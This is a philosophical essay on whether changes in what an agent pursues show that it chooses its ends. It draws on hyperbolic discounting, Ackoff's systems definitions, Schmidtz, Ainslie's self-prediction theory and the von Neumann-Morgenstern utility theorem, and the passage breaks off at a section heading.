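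The appearance can be stronger when an observer sees more of the agent's choices. Suppose the agent faces three such offers in a row, and the larger reward is 65 in the first, 100 in the second and 130 in the third. In the first, the agent wants the 60 from the start. In the second, it plans to wait and then takes the 60. In the third, it waits for the 130, which it values at 65 on day 10. The same formula with the same constant produces all three results, but an observer might think that the agent began without any self-control, then tried to be patient and failed, and finally succeeded.

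The argument's conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose that before watching, the observer thought there was a 60% chance that the agent had one fixed goal, a 20% chance that it followed a delay rule, and a 20% chance that it selected its ends. Seeing the agent switch rules out the fixed goal. If the other two explanations made a switch equally likely, each now has a probability of 50%. The switch is therefore evidence of selection, because it raised the probability of selection from 20% to 50%. The argument can establish only that the switch gave the observer no reason to prefer selection to the delay rule.

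The argument also depends on how plausible the delay rule was before the switch. If the observer had given it only a 2% chance, and selection 20%, he should think selection about 91% likely after the switch. A figure as low as 2% may be reasonable for people choosing between small sums of money, since few of the students in Halevy's experiments fitted the standard hyperbolic account. However, hunger, a craving or a shortage of cash can also make an agent switch without selecting an end, so the observer has to compare selection with all these causes together. The argument is therefore more convincing when it covers any unchosen cause of switching, with the delay rule as the simplest example.

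### Whether the conditions were constant

In the 60-or-100 example, the amounts and dates stayed the same but the delays changed. Whether the conditions were constant depends on which of these the observer describes.

Ackoff allowed for this, because he defined the state of a system as its relevant properties at a given time and thought that relevance depends on the purpose of the research. To an architect, a house and its heating form one system, whereas a mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment. But Ackoff held that a system's environment includes everything outside it that can affect its state. Delay affects what this agent chooses, so delay belongs among the conditions.

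The agent looks purposeful because the observer has left out delay. Once the observer includes delay, the agent no longer counts as purposeful. It seeks the 100 when the 60 is more than a day away, and the 60 when the 60 is less than a day away. The starting state determines the goal, so the agent is multi-goal-seeking. It is arguably purposive too, since both goals are amounts of the same thing. It is like the computer that plays two games, except that its goal depends on the passing of time instead of an instruction.

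This correction creates a problem for Ackoff's criterion, because the observer can keep adding variables, such as how hungry the agent is, what it can smell and what it remembers. Ackoff's definition requires the agent to change goals while its internal or external state stays the same. If everything the agent does has a sufficient cause, then a complete enough description of its state and surroundings will determine its goal, so the agent will never change goals under constant conditions, and people would be multi-goal-seeking as well.

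The same thing happens to the electronic rat. It turns to the right after the first collision and to the left after the second because something in it has recorded the first. If the observer counts that record as part of the rat's state, the rat can do only one thing at each step, like a thermostat.

An observer can also misjudge whether the agent's ends have changed. Ackoff describes a high-school student whose goal is first to reach the second year and then to pass it, and whose objective throughout is to graduate. Someone who knew only the yearly goals might think the student kept choosing new ends, when each goal was a step toward graduating. This mistake is less likely in the wine example, because drinking the bottle is not a step toward a clear head.

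### Agents that choose at random

If a complete description of the conditions rules out every deterministic agent, only agents that behave partly at random can meet Ackoff's criterion. He accepted that a random device could be enough. In his example, a system has two elements. One pursues goal A in environment 1 and goal B in environment 2, and the other does the reverse. A controller, which Ackoff suggests could be a computer using random numbers, turns on one element or the other with certain probabilities. The whole system can then pursue either goal in either environment, so he classes it as purposeful.

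Suppose someone built such a machine to choose between the 60 and the 100. An observer who saw it take different rewards under identical conditions would be right to infer that it selects its ends in Ackoff's sense. But when the neighbour says that the woman chooses what to live for, he also means that she considers sobriety and wine and settles on one for a reason. We can validly infer selection from behaviour under Ackoff's criterion only because it uses a weaker sense of "selection".

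His definition of value has a similar weakness. The relative value of an outcome for a purposeful system is the probability that the system will produce it when it could produce any of the outcomes with certainty. The preferred outcome is the one with the highest relative value. If an agent takes tea seven times out of ten and coffee the other three, tea has a relative value of 0.7 and coffee 0.3.

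For an agent that follows a fixed rule, these numbers show only which option the agent chooses. On day 0 the 100 has a relative value of 1 and the 60 has 0, and on day 10 the values are reversed. The day 0 values would be the same if the larger reward were a million. An observer who ignores delay and pools the agent's answers from every day except day 9 will find that it named the 100 on nine days out of ten. The observer may conclude that the 100 has a relative value of 0.9 and is the agent's preferred outcome, even though the agent always takes the 60 on the day it can.

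When an agent's tastes vary, ranking options by the probability of choosing them can give the wrong order, because that probability measures how often the agent wants an option but not how much. In Strack and Taubinsky's snack example, the unhealthy snack would have a relative value of 0.8, although the healthy one is better for the woman on average.

Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, had earlier kept these two quantities apart, using one symbol for the probability that an individual selects a course of action and another for the value of an outcome. In that paper, an individual is in a "purposeful state" if it wants some outcome, has at least two courses of action that could produce it with unequal chances of success, and has a probability above zero of selecting each of the two. Someone who always picks the more effective of two means therefore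 doesn't meet the definition in that situation, while someone who occasionally picks the worse one by mistake does. Randomness in choice may come from selecting among ends, but it may also come from varying tastes or from error.

### Choosing ends by deliberation

People seem to choose some of their ends by thinking about them, and the deflationary argument has to allow for this. In economists' usual model, an agent reasons about how to get what it wants but not about what to want. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that ordinary reasoning about means is enough to explain how someone can rationally choose even an end she pursues for its own sake.

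Schmidtz begins with a man who wakes up wanting to run two miles. If he wants to run for its own sake, running is a final end. If he wants to run in order to be healthy, running is an instrumental end. If he wants to run because he wants aerobic exercise, Schmidtz calls running a constitutive end, since the run would itself be the exercise. Someone can choose an instrumental or constitutive end by asking whether it serves the further end, but with a final end there seems to be nothing further to ask about.

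To solve this problem, Schmidtz introduces a fourth kind of end, the maieutic end, named after Socrates' description of teaching as midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know what to do with her life. She considers the possibilities, decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school. She has now achieved her earlier aim of settling on a career, and can go on to pursue surgery for its own sake.

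If Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery may seem to be only a means to having one. Schmidtz replies that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it later. He may have encouraged his own love of writing because it would help him get a university job, but he suggests that he could still want to write after retiring. Whether people's reasons change in this way is a question about psychology, which the definitions cannot settle. Kate may also still value having a career, but she no longer has to look for one unless she loses the one she has.

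Millgram's car salesman seems to show the opposite, since he ignored his cultivated liking for the extras once he lost the job. The difference may be how far the desire has become part of the person's life. For Schmidtz, a person who wants someone to love does so by coming to love a particular person, and then treats that person's happiness as worth pursuing for its own sake. This happens gradually, through habit and growing commitment, and Schmidtz does not claim that people can adopt ends at will.

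Not all ends can be chosen in this way, because the person needs something to start from. Schmidtz largely agrees with Harry Frankfurt that nobody can ask what to care about unless he already cares about some things. Survival and the wish to be competent are his examples of ends that most people simply find in themselves. But he thinks these starting points can be temporary. Someone who at first merely wants to survive may look for things to live for, and finding them gives her a new reason to survive. Schmidtz offers this as an account of how people could come to choose their ends rationally. He says it is hard to tell whether everyone's ends develop this way, and some people are simply gripped by an end.

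Kate's choice does not fit Ackoff's criterion well. Suppose her talents and interests clearly favour surgery, and she would reach the same decision every time she considered it. Then her starting state determines her goal, and Ackoff would have to class her as multi-goal-seeking, although she has chosen her end in the ordinary sense. Now suppose that no option stands out. Schmidtz thinks that at some point the best she can do is pick one and get on with her life, hoping to grow into it. She might then pick differently under the same conditions, so she meets Ackoff's criterion only when her reasons don't settle the choice. She still differs from the machine with the random controller, because she comes to care about surgery and reorganises her life around it, whereas the machine may turn on its other element the next time.

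### What the argument covers and what it leaves alone

The deflationary argument applies best to changes of aim that occur as a reward comes close, favour the nearer reward and fade once the opportunity has passed. The woman's switch to wine at seven and Ann's preference for a second beer both fit this description. In such cases, an observer who knows about discounting, hunger and craving need not suppose that the person chose a new purpose.

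Kate's decision is different. Medical school delays most of the rewards of surgery by years, so their nearness did not make surgery attractive to her. Her new aim also lasts, and it came from considering what she might do with her life. A delay rule takes rewards as given, so it doesn't explain why a person counts something as a reward or how Kate came to want to be a surgeon.

A single episode can include both kinds of change. If the woman decided to stay sober after thinking seriously about her health, she chose that end by deliberation. Discounting could then explain why she dropped it at seven, but not why she adopted it.

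Even in the cases it fits, the argument does not show that the agent selects nothing. A delay rule could have produced the person's behaviour, but something else may have produced it. Similarly, someone who hears piano music through a wall may infer that a pianist is next door. If he then learns that the house has a player piano, he loses that reason for believing in the pianist, but a pianist may still be there.

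A rule can also describe the results of deliberation. The hyperbolic formula gives a reward's value but not how the agent arrives at it. A person who thought carefully each morning, and gave near rewards extra weight each time, could make exactly the choices the formula predicts. The third premise is true of the agent in the 60-or-100 example because the example describes an agent that only calculates. Applying the premise to a person requires the further claim that she only calculates too. The argument also concerns only what an observer can infer. It doesn't explain why the agent itself feels free, which Ainslie explains by the way people try to predict their own choices.

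### Observations that would separate the explanations

An observer who can do more than watch a single switch has several ways to tell a fixed delay rule from taste shocks (random changes in what the agent wants) and from deliberate selection. The table lists the result to expect under each explanation in a simple case.

| Observation | Fixed delay rule | Taste shocks | Deliberate selection |
|---|---|---|---|
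| Offer the same rewards at the same delays on many occasions | The same choice every time | Choices that vary from one occasion to the next | The same choice for a long period, perhaps followed by a lasting change |
| Change the agent's hunger or mood but not the delays | No change | A change, if the shocks come from that state | Little change |
| After a switch, postpone both rewards equally | A return to the earlier choice | Usually a return to the earlier choice | No return |
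| Take away the reason for which the agent first adopted the end | Does not apply | Does not apply | The agent may keep the end |

Repeating the offer is the most direct way to distinguish a delay rule from taste shocks. If the agent follows a delay rule, the observer can also estimate its k from some choices and use that k to predict others. For example, if the agent values a reward two days away at half its amount, the observer can predict that it will wait for 130 but not for 110. If a person's tastes vary, the observer's predictions will sometimes be wrong at any delay. Strack and Taubinsky's proposed pricing method helps to show whether such a person is also inconsistent.

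Postponing the rewards helps distinguish a preference reversal from a lasting purpose, such as Kate's wish to be a surgeon. Suppose that on day 10, just as the agent reaches for the 60, the observer delays both rewards by ten days. The delays are now the same as on day 0, so the agent goes back to preferring the 100. Kate, by contrast, still wants to be a surgeon if her medical school postpones the start of term by a year. Postponement can't distinguish a delay rule from taste shocks, though. A time-consistent person with varying tastes will usually go back to preferring the 100 too, because she can infer little from a craving tonight about what she will want in ten days.

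A lasting change of taste would also survive postponement, as with the man who tired of his mustard, so a stable new end is not enough to show that someone selected it. Better evidence would be that the person compared several ends beforehand and that her choice depended on considerations such as her talents. In Schmidtz's example, Kate also enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and she realises that it will never give her a sense of competence. Her behaviour after losing an end would also be evidence. If an injury ended her career as a surgeon and she began to look for another, this would suggest that she still had the more general aim of finding a career. An agent that only weighs available rewards by their delay would have no reason to look.

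These tests are hardest to apply where deliberate selection is most likely. Researchers can offer someone a snack every week, but few people choose a career more than two or three times, and nobody can repeat the choice under the same conditions. For choices like these, researchers have to rely partly on what people report about their own reasoning. If Holton is right about judgment shift, the woman with the wine may sincerely report at seven that she has thought it over and decided to drink. Asking her again the next morning would help, since a person who had adopted a new end would be more likely to stand by it once the wine was gone.

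## Whether the experience of free choice comes from predicting oneself

At seven o'clock the woman with the wine doesn't know whether she will drink, and it seems to her that she is the one who decides. Ainslie argues in *'Free Will' as Recursive Self-Prediction* that both impressions are accurate, even though earlier causes fully determine what she does. In his theory, people treat a present choice as a sign of how they will choose later. This prediction changes what they stand to gain or lose, which changes the choice, which changes the prediction again.

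### Earlier and later selves partly at odds

The theory starts from hyperbolic discounting. The agent in the 60-or-100 example plans to wait for the 100 and then takes the 60. If the same offer returns every ten days, the agent can have 60 on day 20 or 100 on day 22, and so on. On day 10 it wants the 60 at once, but it wants the 100 from every later offer. When day 20 arrives, it will want the 60 that day and the 100 from then on, and the same will happen at each later offer.

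Ainslie calls this relationship limited warfare. A drinker tonight and the same drinker next week both want long-term sobriety, but each would like an exception for her own evening. He compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Waiting counts as cooperating, and taking the early reward as defecting.

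Between two people, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. Ainslie acknowledges that a person can't punish her past self, but he thinks a loss of confidence has the same effect. If she drinks tonight, she will have less reason next week to believe that abstaining will achieve anything, and so less reason to abstain.

The main example in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* is a dieter, who also appears in Ainslie (2009). A single piece of chocolate won't detectably change her weight, but if she eats it, she loses her expectation that she will stick to the diet. When a food tempts her, she guesses that she will resist, which makes the benefits of the diet seem more likely and gives her more to lose by eating. Then she notices a loophole. She might use it and later decide that it was a lapse, and this possibility lowers her expectation of success, so she has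 less to lose. Eating and abstaining may become about equally attractive, until some further thought tips her prediction one way or the other. The food and the benefits of being slim stay the same throughout.

Appetite may be part of a similar loop. A craving makes a person more likely to give in, and the expectation of giving in stimulates appetite, which makes the craving worse. Ainslie expects this to most affect people with weak to moderate resolve, such as recovering addicts. Someone who never restrains herself keeps her appetite fairly satisfied, and someone who is certain she will abstain has no meal or drink to prepare for. If he is right, a sudden craving can come from the person's own deliberations, when she doubts that she will resist.

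### The arithmetic of choosing in series

Self-prediction can strengthen restraint only if a series of larger rewards can outweigh a series of smaller ones even when the first small reward is available immediately. The table shows the sum of the discounted rewards from the repeated 60-or-100 offer, valued on day 10 with k = 0.5 as before.

| Number of choices in the series | Always taking the 60 | Always waiting for the 100 |
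|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| 5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

On the first choice, the larger reward is worth 10 units less to the agent than the smaller one. On each later choice it is worth more. The 100 is worth 14.3 and the 60 is worth 10 on the second choice, and they are worth 8.3 and 5.5 on the third. The smaller rewards still have the higher total over four choices, but the larger ones do over five. An agent that had to make all five choices at once on day 10 would therefore wait.

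Grouping the choices doesn't change which option an exponential agent prefers. With δ = 0.7, the 100 is worth 49/60 as much to it as the 60 on day 10, and the ratio is the same for every later pair. It therefore prefers the 60s however many pairs it adds together.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.95 does become more patient as the series gets longer. It prefers the smaller rewards in a series of three choices, by 88.7 to 88.3, but the larger ones in a series of four, by 98.0 to 95.2. Ainslie, in *"Eyes open" self-control*, argues that quasi-hyperbolic functions are inadequate for modelling internal self-control, and that the pure hyperbola works better because it gives distant rewards relatively high values. This example supports him only in part. However long the series, the later choices add at most about 22.6 units to the quasi-hyperbolic agent's reasons for waiting,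 while the hyperbolic agent's total keeps growing slowly. But both agents can overcome this temptation by choosing in series.

The table leaves out the most attractive plan, which is to take the 60 today and wait for the 100 every time after that. Over five choices, this plan is worth 93.0, compared with 83.0 for always waiting. So to have a reason to wait today, the agent must see that more choices are coming and also believe that taking the 60 now would make it less likely to wait later.

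Suppose there are ten choices, and waiting on all of the last nine is worth about 16.3 units more on day 10 than taking the 60 each time. The agent expects one lapse to end its patience for good. If it waits today, it thinks it will either wait on all nine later occasions or take the 60 each time. It should then wait today only if it thinks the probability of waiting all nine times is above about 61%, because 0.61 × 16.3 is roughly the 10 units it gives up by waiting. At 70% the expected later gain is 11.4 units, so it waits, while at 50% the gain is only 8.2 and it takes the 60.

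Two agents with the same formula and the same offers can therefore behave differently because one is slightly more confident than the other. Their behaviour may then widen the gap, since waiting tends to raise an agent's confidence and lapsing tends to lower it. An observer who knew the amounts, the dates and k, but not each agent's confidence, could not predict which would wait.

### Experiments with grouped choices

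In an experiment published in 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a smaller amount immediately or a larger amount a week later. Some students chose every week for five weeks, and others had to choose for all five weeks in the first week. According to Ainslie, the students who chose week by week were much more likely to take the smaller amount, whether the reward was money or pizza.

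People's patience can also depend on the size of a reward, so the students might have waited because five payments together seemed like a large sum. Rats help rule out this explanation, because researchers have found an effect of amount on patience only in humans. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between immediate and delayed sugar water. They looked for the immediate amount that each rat liked as much as a standard delayed amount. A press produced the chosen reward once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. The rats tolerated delay better when the rewards came in threes.

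The rats also seemed slightly more patient after the grouping had stopped, but this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The same rats had gone through both conditions, so something other than the grouping may have caused the difference. Stein, Smits and colleagues (2013) later studied food rewards in *Effects of Reward Bundling on Male Rats' Preference for Larger–Later Food Rewards*. They write that earlier research had found greater patience with grouped rewards in both humans and other animals, and that an ordinary hyperbolic model can predict this effect.

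These results support the arithmetic, but in each case the researchers did the grouping. A rat whose single press produced three rewards could not choose the immediate sugar water for the first and then choose patiently for the other two. Ainslie's theory of the will also requires that people can bind a series of choices together merely by expecting later choices to resemble the present one.

Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing this in another condition. They let students choose freely each week but suggested that their present choice predicted their later ones. This moderately increased the preference for the larger amounts. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues used a similar design with smokers and nonsmokers. Ainslie reports that the smokers began much less patient than the nonsmokers and became more patient both when they had to choose for a whole series and when the researchers only suggested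 the connection. The nonsmokers became no more patient in either condition.

Ainslie infers that the nonsmokers already controlled their impulses, while the smokers had not yet learned a strategy for doing so. That fits the results, but the nonsmokers may have had less room to improve. A student who hears the suggestion that this week's choice predicts next week's may also take it as a hint that the researchers approve of waiting.

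### Why the theory resists direct testing

Ainslie accepts that experiments cannot directly test whether self-prediction alone binds choices together. A person who knows she is in an experiment can treat it as an exception to her everyday rules, so her choice there sets no precedent. Brain imaging can locate some processes involved in motivation but cannot show whether someone is thinking of tonight's drink as a test case.

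Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann tried to observe self-prediction from outside by having 200 adults do long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Two days before each occasion, participants said how much they intended to do and how much they thought they would actually do. The first time, they also said how much they expected to revise these estimates by the second time. They showed little awareness that they could learn from their behaviour on the first occasion how they might behave on the second. But nobody had asked them to exercise self-control, so they may not have regarded their stated intentions as resolutions.

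The theory is even harder to test because it can also explain successful self-control. Ainslie can attribute an adult's consistent choices to personal rules that hide an underlying tendency to reverse, as he does with the nonsmokers. The many students in Halevy's experiments who kept to their plans therefore neither refute nor support the theory, since they could be following such rules or could have no tendency to reverse.

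People's reports of their reasoning raise a similar problem. Ainslie (2021) set out his account for open commentary in *Willpower with and without effort*, and Bulley and Schacter (2022) objected that it was "resistant to disconfirmation". They imagine a careful experiment in which people say they resolved to wait only because they foresaw the long-term benefits, without thinking about their own later behaviour. A defender could reply that the self-prediction was implicit. Unless the theory specifies what implicit self-prediction would look like, no report of this kind can count against it. This is a serious objection to the claim that self-prediction holds ordinary resolutions in place, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic or the results with grouped rewards.

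### The smoker and the toboggan

Ainslie (2007), in *Thought Experiments on Will*, uses imagined cases to make up for the lack of controlled experiments. One comes from his collaborator John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She then seems to have no reason to refuse the cigarette. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems just as pointless. The cigarette is worth resisting only while her future smoking is in doubt, which suggests that she refuses it to protect a precedent.

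The arithmetic gives the same result. If nothing the agent does on day 10 can affect its later choices, those choices add the same amount to both options, so the 60 is better by 10 units. The case is less decisive for someone who minds the harm of one cigarette or wants to keep the promise she made to herself this morning.

Another case adapts the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight. You keep the money even if you later decide not to drink, so you will have no reason to drink that afternoon. Because you know this in advance, it is hard to see how you could form the intention.

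Ainslie replaces the scanner with a film role. You are a mediocre actor playing someone who must go down a frightening toboggan run. A stuntman can do the run, but first you have to play a scene in which you are terrified at the prospect, and the director will fire you if you aren't convincing. You can't fake the fear, but the run does scare you, so you sign up to do it yourself. You could still back out once the scene is over.

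When Ainslie puts the problem to lecture audiences, they say it would be rational to back out, but they can't explain how someone who knew this could intend to go.

1. You can't intend to go down the run if you expect to back out.
2. If only the run itself mattered after the scene, you would back out, and you know this beforehand.
3. So you can form the intention only if backing out would cost you something else.
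4. The only thing you can irrevocably put at stake is the credibility of your own future resolutions.

On this view, it is rational to go. When you sign up, you expect to care later about what backing out would imply for other frightening situations. The more of these situations you take into account, the more firmly you can intend to go. Ainslie concludes that the will affects choices and is also affected by the choices one expects to make.

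The fourth step is the weakest. An actor might also care about her word to the director, or about embarrassment in front of the crew. Resolute choice, the view that it is rational to carry out a plan one was right to adopt, can explain her intention without any stake. Ainslie's explanation also implies that an actor who expected no more difficult resolutions in her life would have nothing to pledge and so could not play the scene, which isn't obvious. The case gives good reason to think that a calculation about the run alone leaves something out, but self-prediction is one of several candidates for what is missing.

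### From feedback to felt freedom

Ainslie tries to explain two features of choices that feel free, the first of which is unpredictability. William James told an audience that he could walk home by either Oxford Street or Divinity Avenue, and that afterwards nobody could say the other route had been impossible. Ainslie thinks the experience behind this is ignorance, since for all James knew he might take either street. Similarly, the woman with the wine can't work out at seven what she will do by adding up her desires, because the total depends partly on a prediction she is still making.

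The experience of free choice also requires initiative, the sense that a person adds something to the motives she already has. If her choices were unpredictable only because they came from a random event in her brain, she would feel that they were happening to her. The philosopher James Garson had suggested that choice is chaotic in the technical sense, meaning that ongoing feedback lets tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different outcomes. But chaos alone can't supply initiative, since weather systems are chaotic too and nobody thinks they have free will. Ainslie argues that the feedback must be part of the process of willing itself. As the dieter watches to see whether she will hold out, her guess about herself changes her incentives and so helps to determine whether she does.

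A single observation about oneself can outweigh a strong habit. Ainslie retells the psychologist David Premack's story of a father who left his children waiting in the rain while he went for cigarettes. When the father noticed what this implied about his character, he quit smoking immediately, because smoking a cigarette had come to stand for something much larger.

Ainslie holds that a person's choices remain completely predetermined, and that the causes are still interacting while she deliberates. If so, she is right to feel that her incentives had not yet settled the matter and that her own deliberation helped to settle it. Ainslie opposes Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen, who think that people naturally see a responsible agent as an uncaused cause, which determinism rules out. He regards the demand for an uncaused cause as an unnecessary addition to the experience of free choice.

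The disagreement depends on what the feeling of freedom represents. If the woman feels only that her decision isn't fixed until she makes it, and that her thinking contributes to it, her feeling can be accurate under Ainslie's theory. If she feels that she could have decided differently with every thought and circumstance the same, the feeling is false under his theory. He gives no way to measure which of these people feel, so he has shown at most that part of the experience could be accurate.

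The theory also fits some free choices better than others. James's choice of street felt free, but he wasn't resisting any temptation, and taking Oxford Street once would hardly have damaged his confidence in later resolutions. Many other choices are easy to predict and still feel free. Ainslie says these feel free because the person believes they depend on self-prediction, however she represents this to herself. That extends the theory to more cases, but it weakens the claim that the feeling is accurate, since a person can believe that a choice depends on self-prediction when it doesn't.

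### Plans, resolutions and the refusal to reconsider

Michael Bratman explains steadfastness by plans instead of bargains. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he holds that an agent governs herself at a given moment if her own practical standpoint guides what she does. To govern herself over time, she must do this at each relevant moment, and her intentions must also connect like the stages of a plan, with earlier intentions settling questions in advance and later ones carrying them through.

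Bratman objects to the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea of a bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Each side of a bargain must be able to respond to what the other does, but the earlier self is gone by the time the later one keeps or breaks the agreement. This objection matters less for Ainslie, who already grants that no retaliation is possible. In his version, the drinker tonight responds to what she expects of herself next week, which doesn't require the earlier self to still be present.

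Temptation is also a problem for Bratman's own account. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have one glass at tonight's party, knowing that once there you will judge it better to drink heavily, and that you would regret doing so afterwards. You act against your judgment at the time if you keep the resolution, and you break the continuity of your plan if you drop it. Neither looks like full self-governance, yet willpower is supposed to be a central case of it.

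His solution is that a planning agent can value governing her own life over time for its own sake. At the party this concern gives her a reason to keep the morning's resolution, and if it is strong enough, her present standpoint favours the single glass. She then acts on both her judgment and her plan. Other concerns can outweigh this one, so the solution covers only some cases. *On self-governance over time* (2021) accepts Bratman's use of self-governance to ground rational principles for single moments, but doubts that any notion of self-governance over time can ground rational principles in the same way.

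If Monterosso's angel tells you at the party that tonight will have no effect on your later drinking, you have no precedent to protect, and Ainslie's theory implies that your resolve should collapse. Bratman's agent still has a reason to stop at one glass, because drinking more would break the plan she made this morning. Many people would probably still feel some pull to keep the resolution. If so, future rewards can't be the only thing that sustains resolutions, though a defender of Ainslie could attribute the pull to habit.

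The philosopher Richard Holton argues instead that strength of will consists largely in not reconsidering a resolution. He describes temptation as a shift in judgment, so a person who thinks the matter through again while tempted will probably reach the wrong answer. Bratman agrees that not reconsidering is often a good strategy, but points out that people sometimes reconsider and still hold firm.

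Ainslie accepts that refusing to reconsider is one way to control impulses, and often the one people notice most. He compares it to "holding your breath", since a person can ignore a possible pleasure for only so long, especially when thinking about it is pleasant. Keeping her attention elsewhere also takes willpower, which he uses in William James's sense of keeping both alternatives in view and knowing what one is giving up.

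This is a good reason to doubt that non-reconsideration can sustain a diet for years, but it is less convincing about a single evening, when holding out for an hour may be enough. Ainslie's own mechanism also depends partly on attention. The dieter must keep seeing the chocolate as a test of her diet even when a loophole would let her see it as an exception. If she can do that, it is unclear why she couldn't sometimes avoid reopening the question.

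### Choosing a purpose or settling a contest

Before any feedback begins, the dieter wants both to be slim and to eat the chocolate. In a case like hers, self-prediction determines which existing desire a person acts on but creates neither desire, even if she can't foresee the result and helps to bring it about.

Ainslie might reject the contrast. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2001 book, *Breakdown of Will*, summarises his view of the will as a bargaining situation among interests that compete but partly cooperate. If a person is nothing more than these interests, no one separate from them picks the winner, and her choosing consists in one interest prevailing through self-prediction. This is a reasonable account of how she chooses between ends, but it doesn't explain how she came to have them.

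If the woman with the wine followed only a delay rule, she would drink whenever the bottle was near enough. If her predictions of her own behaviour also affect her choices, she may drink one evening and abstain the next because of a small difference in confidence that her neighbour can't see. She will then look even more like someone who decides each day what to live for. By Ackoff's criterion she still isn't purposeful, because her confidence is part of her internal state.

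Self-prediction can affect whether someone adopts a new end. Kate has less reason to become a surgeon if she expects to drop out of medical school, and believing that she will persist may help her persist. A rule can also outlast its original purpose. The father in Premack's story may have quit smoking to protect his idea of himself as a parent, and years later value being a non-smoker for its own sake. In both cases, though, something besides self-prediction has to make the end attractive. Kate considers which careers suit her talents, and the father already cared about his children.

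Sartre's young man, whom Bratman discusses, comes closer to choosing a purpose. He must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French, and he thinks he can't weigh the two against each other. Neither is a passing temptation, so hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain his difficulty. If he decides to stay and later changes his mind, he may govern himself at each moment but not over time. Predicting that he will keep to a decision could help him keep to it. But this is equally true of both decisions, so the prediction gives him no reason to prefer one over the other.

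## What the coherence theorems prove, and about which moment

Many economists and philosophers hold that a rational agent's preferences must fit a utility function, and some writers on AI safety expect the same of any sufficiently capable machine. The usual support for this rule is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences at a single moment, so an agent whose preferences reverse over time doesn't necessarily break the rule, though it may seem to.

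### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem assumes four axioms about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of 1.

| Axiom | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Offered tea or coffee, she prefers tea, prefers coffee, or likes them equally |
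| Transitivity | If she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z | If she ranks tea at least as high as coffee and coffee at least as high as water, she ranks tea at least as high as water |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she still prefers X after mixing the same chance of Z into both | She prefers tea to coffee, so she prefers a coin toss for tea or water to a coin toss for coffee or water |
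| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | A 99.9% chance of tea, otherwise water, is better than coffee, and a 0.1% chance is worse |

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

Σ pX(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ pY(o) × u(o)

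Here pX(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X, and each sum runs over the outcomes. The agent therefore ranks lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Preferences among lotteries leave much less freedom in choosing the numbers than Jill had with her lined paper. One can choose only the zero and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

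In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. An agent that satisfies his axioms ranks its possible acts as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities, and an observer can work out both from its preferences.

### The 60-or-100 agent on two days

An outcome can include a date, as in "60 units on day 10", but the axioms do not refer to the time at which the agent has its preferences. To apply the theorem to the 60-or-100 agent, we have to pick a day and use the preferences the agent has on that day. The discount formula covers only guaranteed rewards, so suppose the agent values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of the discounted rewards.

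| | Value on day 0 | Value on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 on day 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 100 on day 12 | 14.3 | 50 |
| Coin toss for the 60 or nothing | 5 | 30 |
| Coin toss for the 100 or nothing | 7.1 | 25 |

On either day, the agent values each lottery at a single number. Any two numbers can be compared, and the comparison is transitive, so the first two axioms hold. The coin toss halves the value of both rewards, which leaves their order unchanged, as independence requires. Any other mixture also preserves the order. Continuity requires that some chance of the better reward be worth exactly as much to the agent as the other reward for certain. On day 0, a 70% chance of the 100 is worth the same as a certain 60, so the agent takes the gamble at 71% and refuses it at 69%. On day 10, a chance of about 83% of the 60 is worth the same as a certain 100.

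The agent therefore maximizes expected utility on both days, but with a different utility function on each. If getting nothing has utility 0 and that day's favourite reward has utility 1, then on day 0 the 60 has utility 0.7 and the 100 has 1. On day 10 the 60 has 1 and the 100 has 0.83. Changing the zero or the unit cannot turn one function into the other, because they rank the two rewards in opposite orders.

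The agent prefers the 100 to the 60 on one day and the 60 to the 100 on the other, but never has both preferences at once. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends the axioms as requirements of rationality, but its definitions don't allow us to combine the two days' preferences and count the result as a violation. Gustafsson defines preferring X to Y as ranking X at least as high as Y while not ranking Y at least as high as X, so nobody can prefer each to the other at the same time.

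To find fault with the agent, a critic needs a further principle that links preferences at different moments, such as Halevy's time consistency. The four axioms don't imply this principle, since the agent satisfies all of them and violates it. The critic has to argue for it separately, for instance on the grounds that other people could take money from an agent whose preferences reverse.

### Whether the theorems concern dominated strategies

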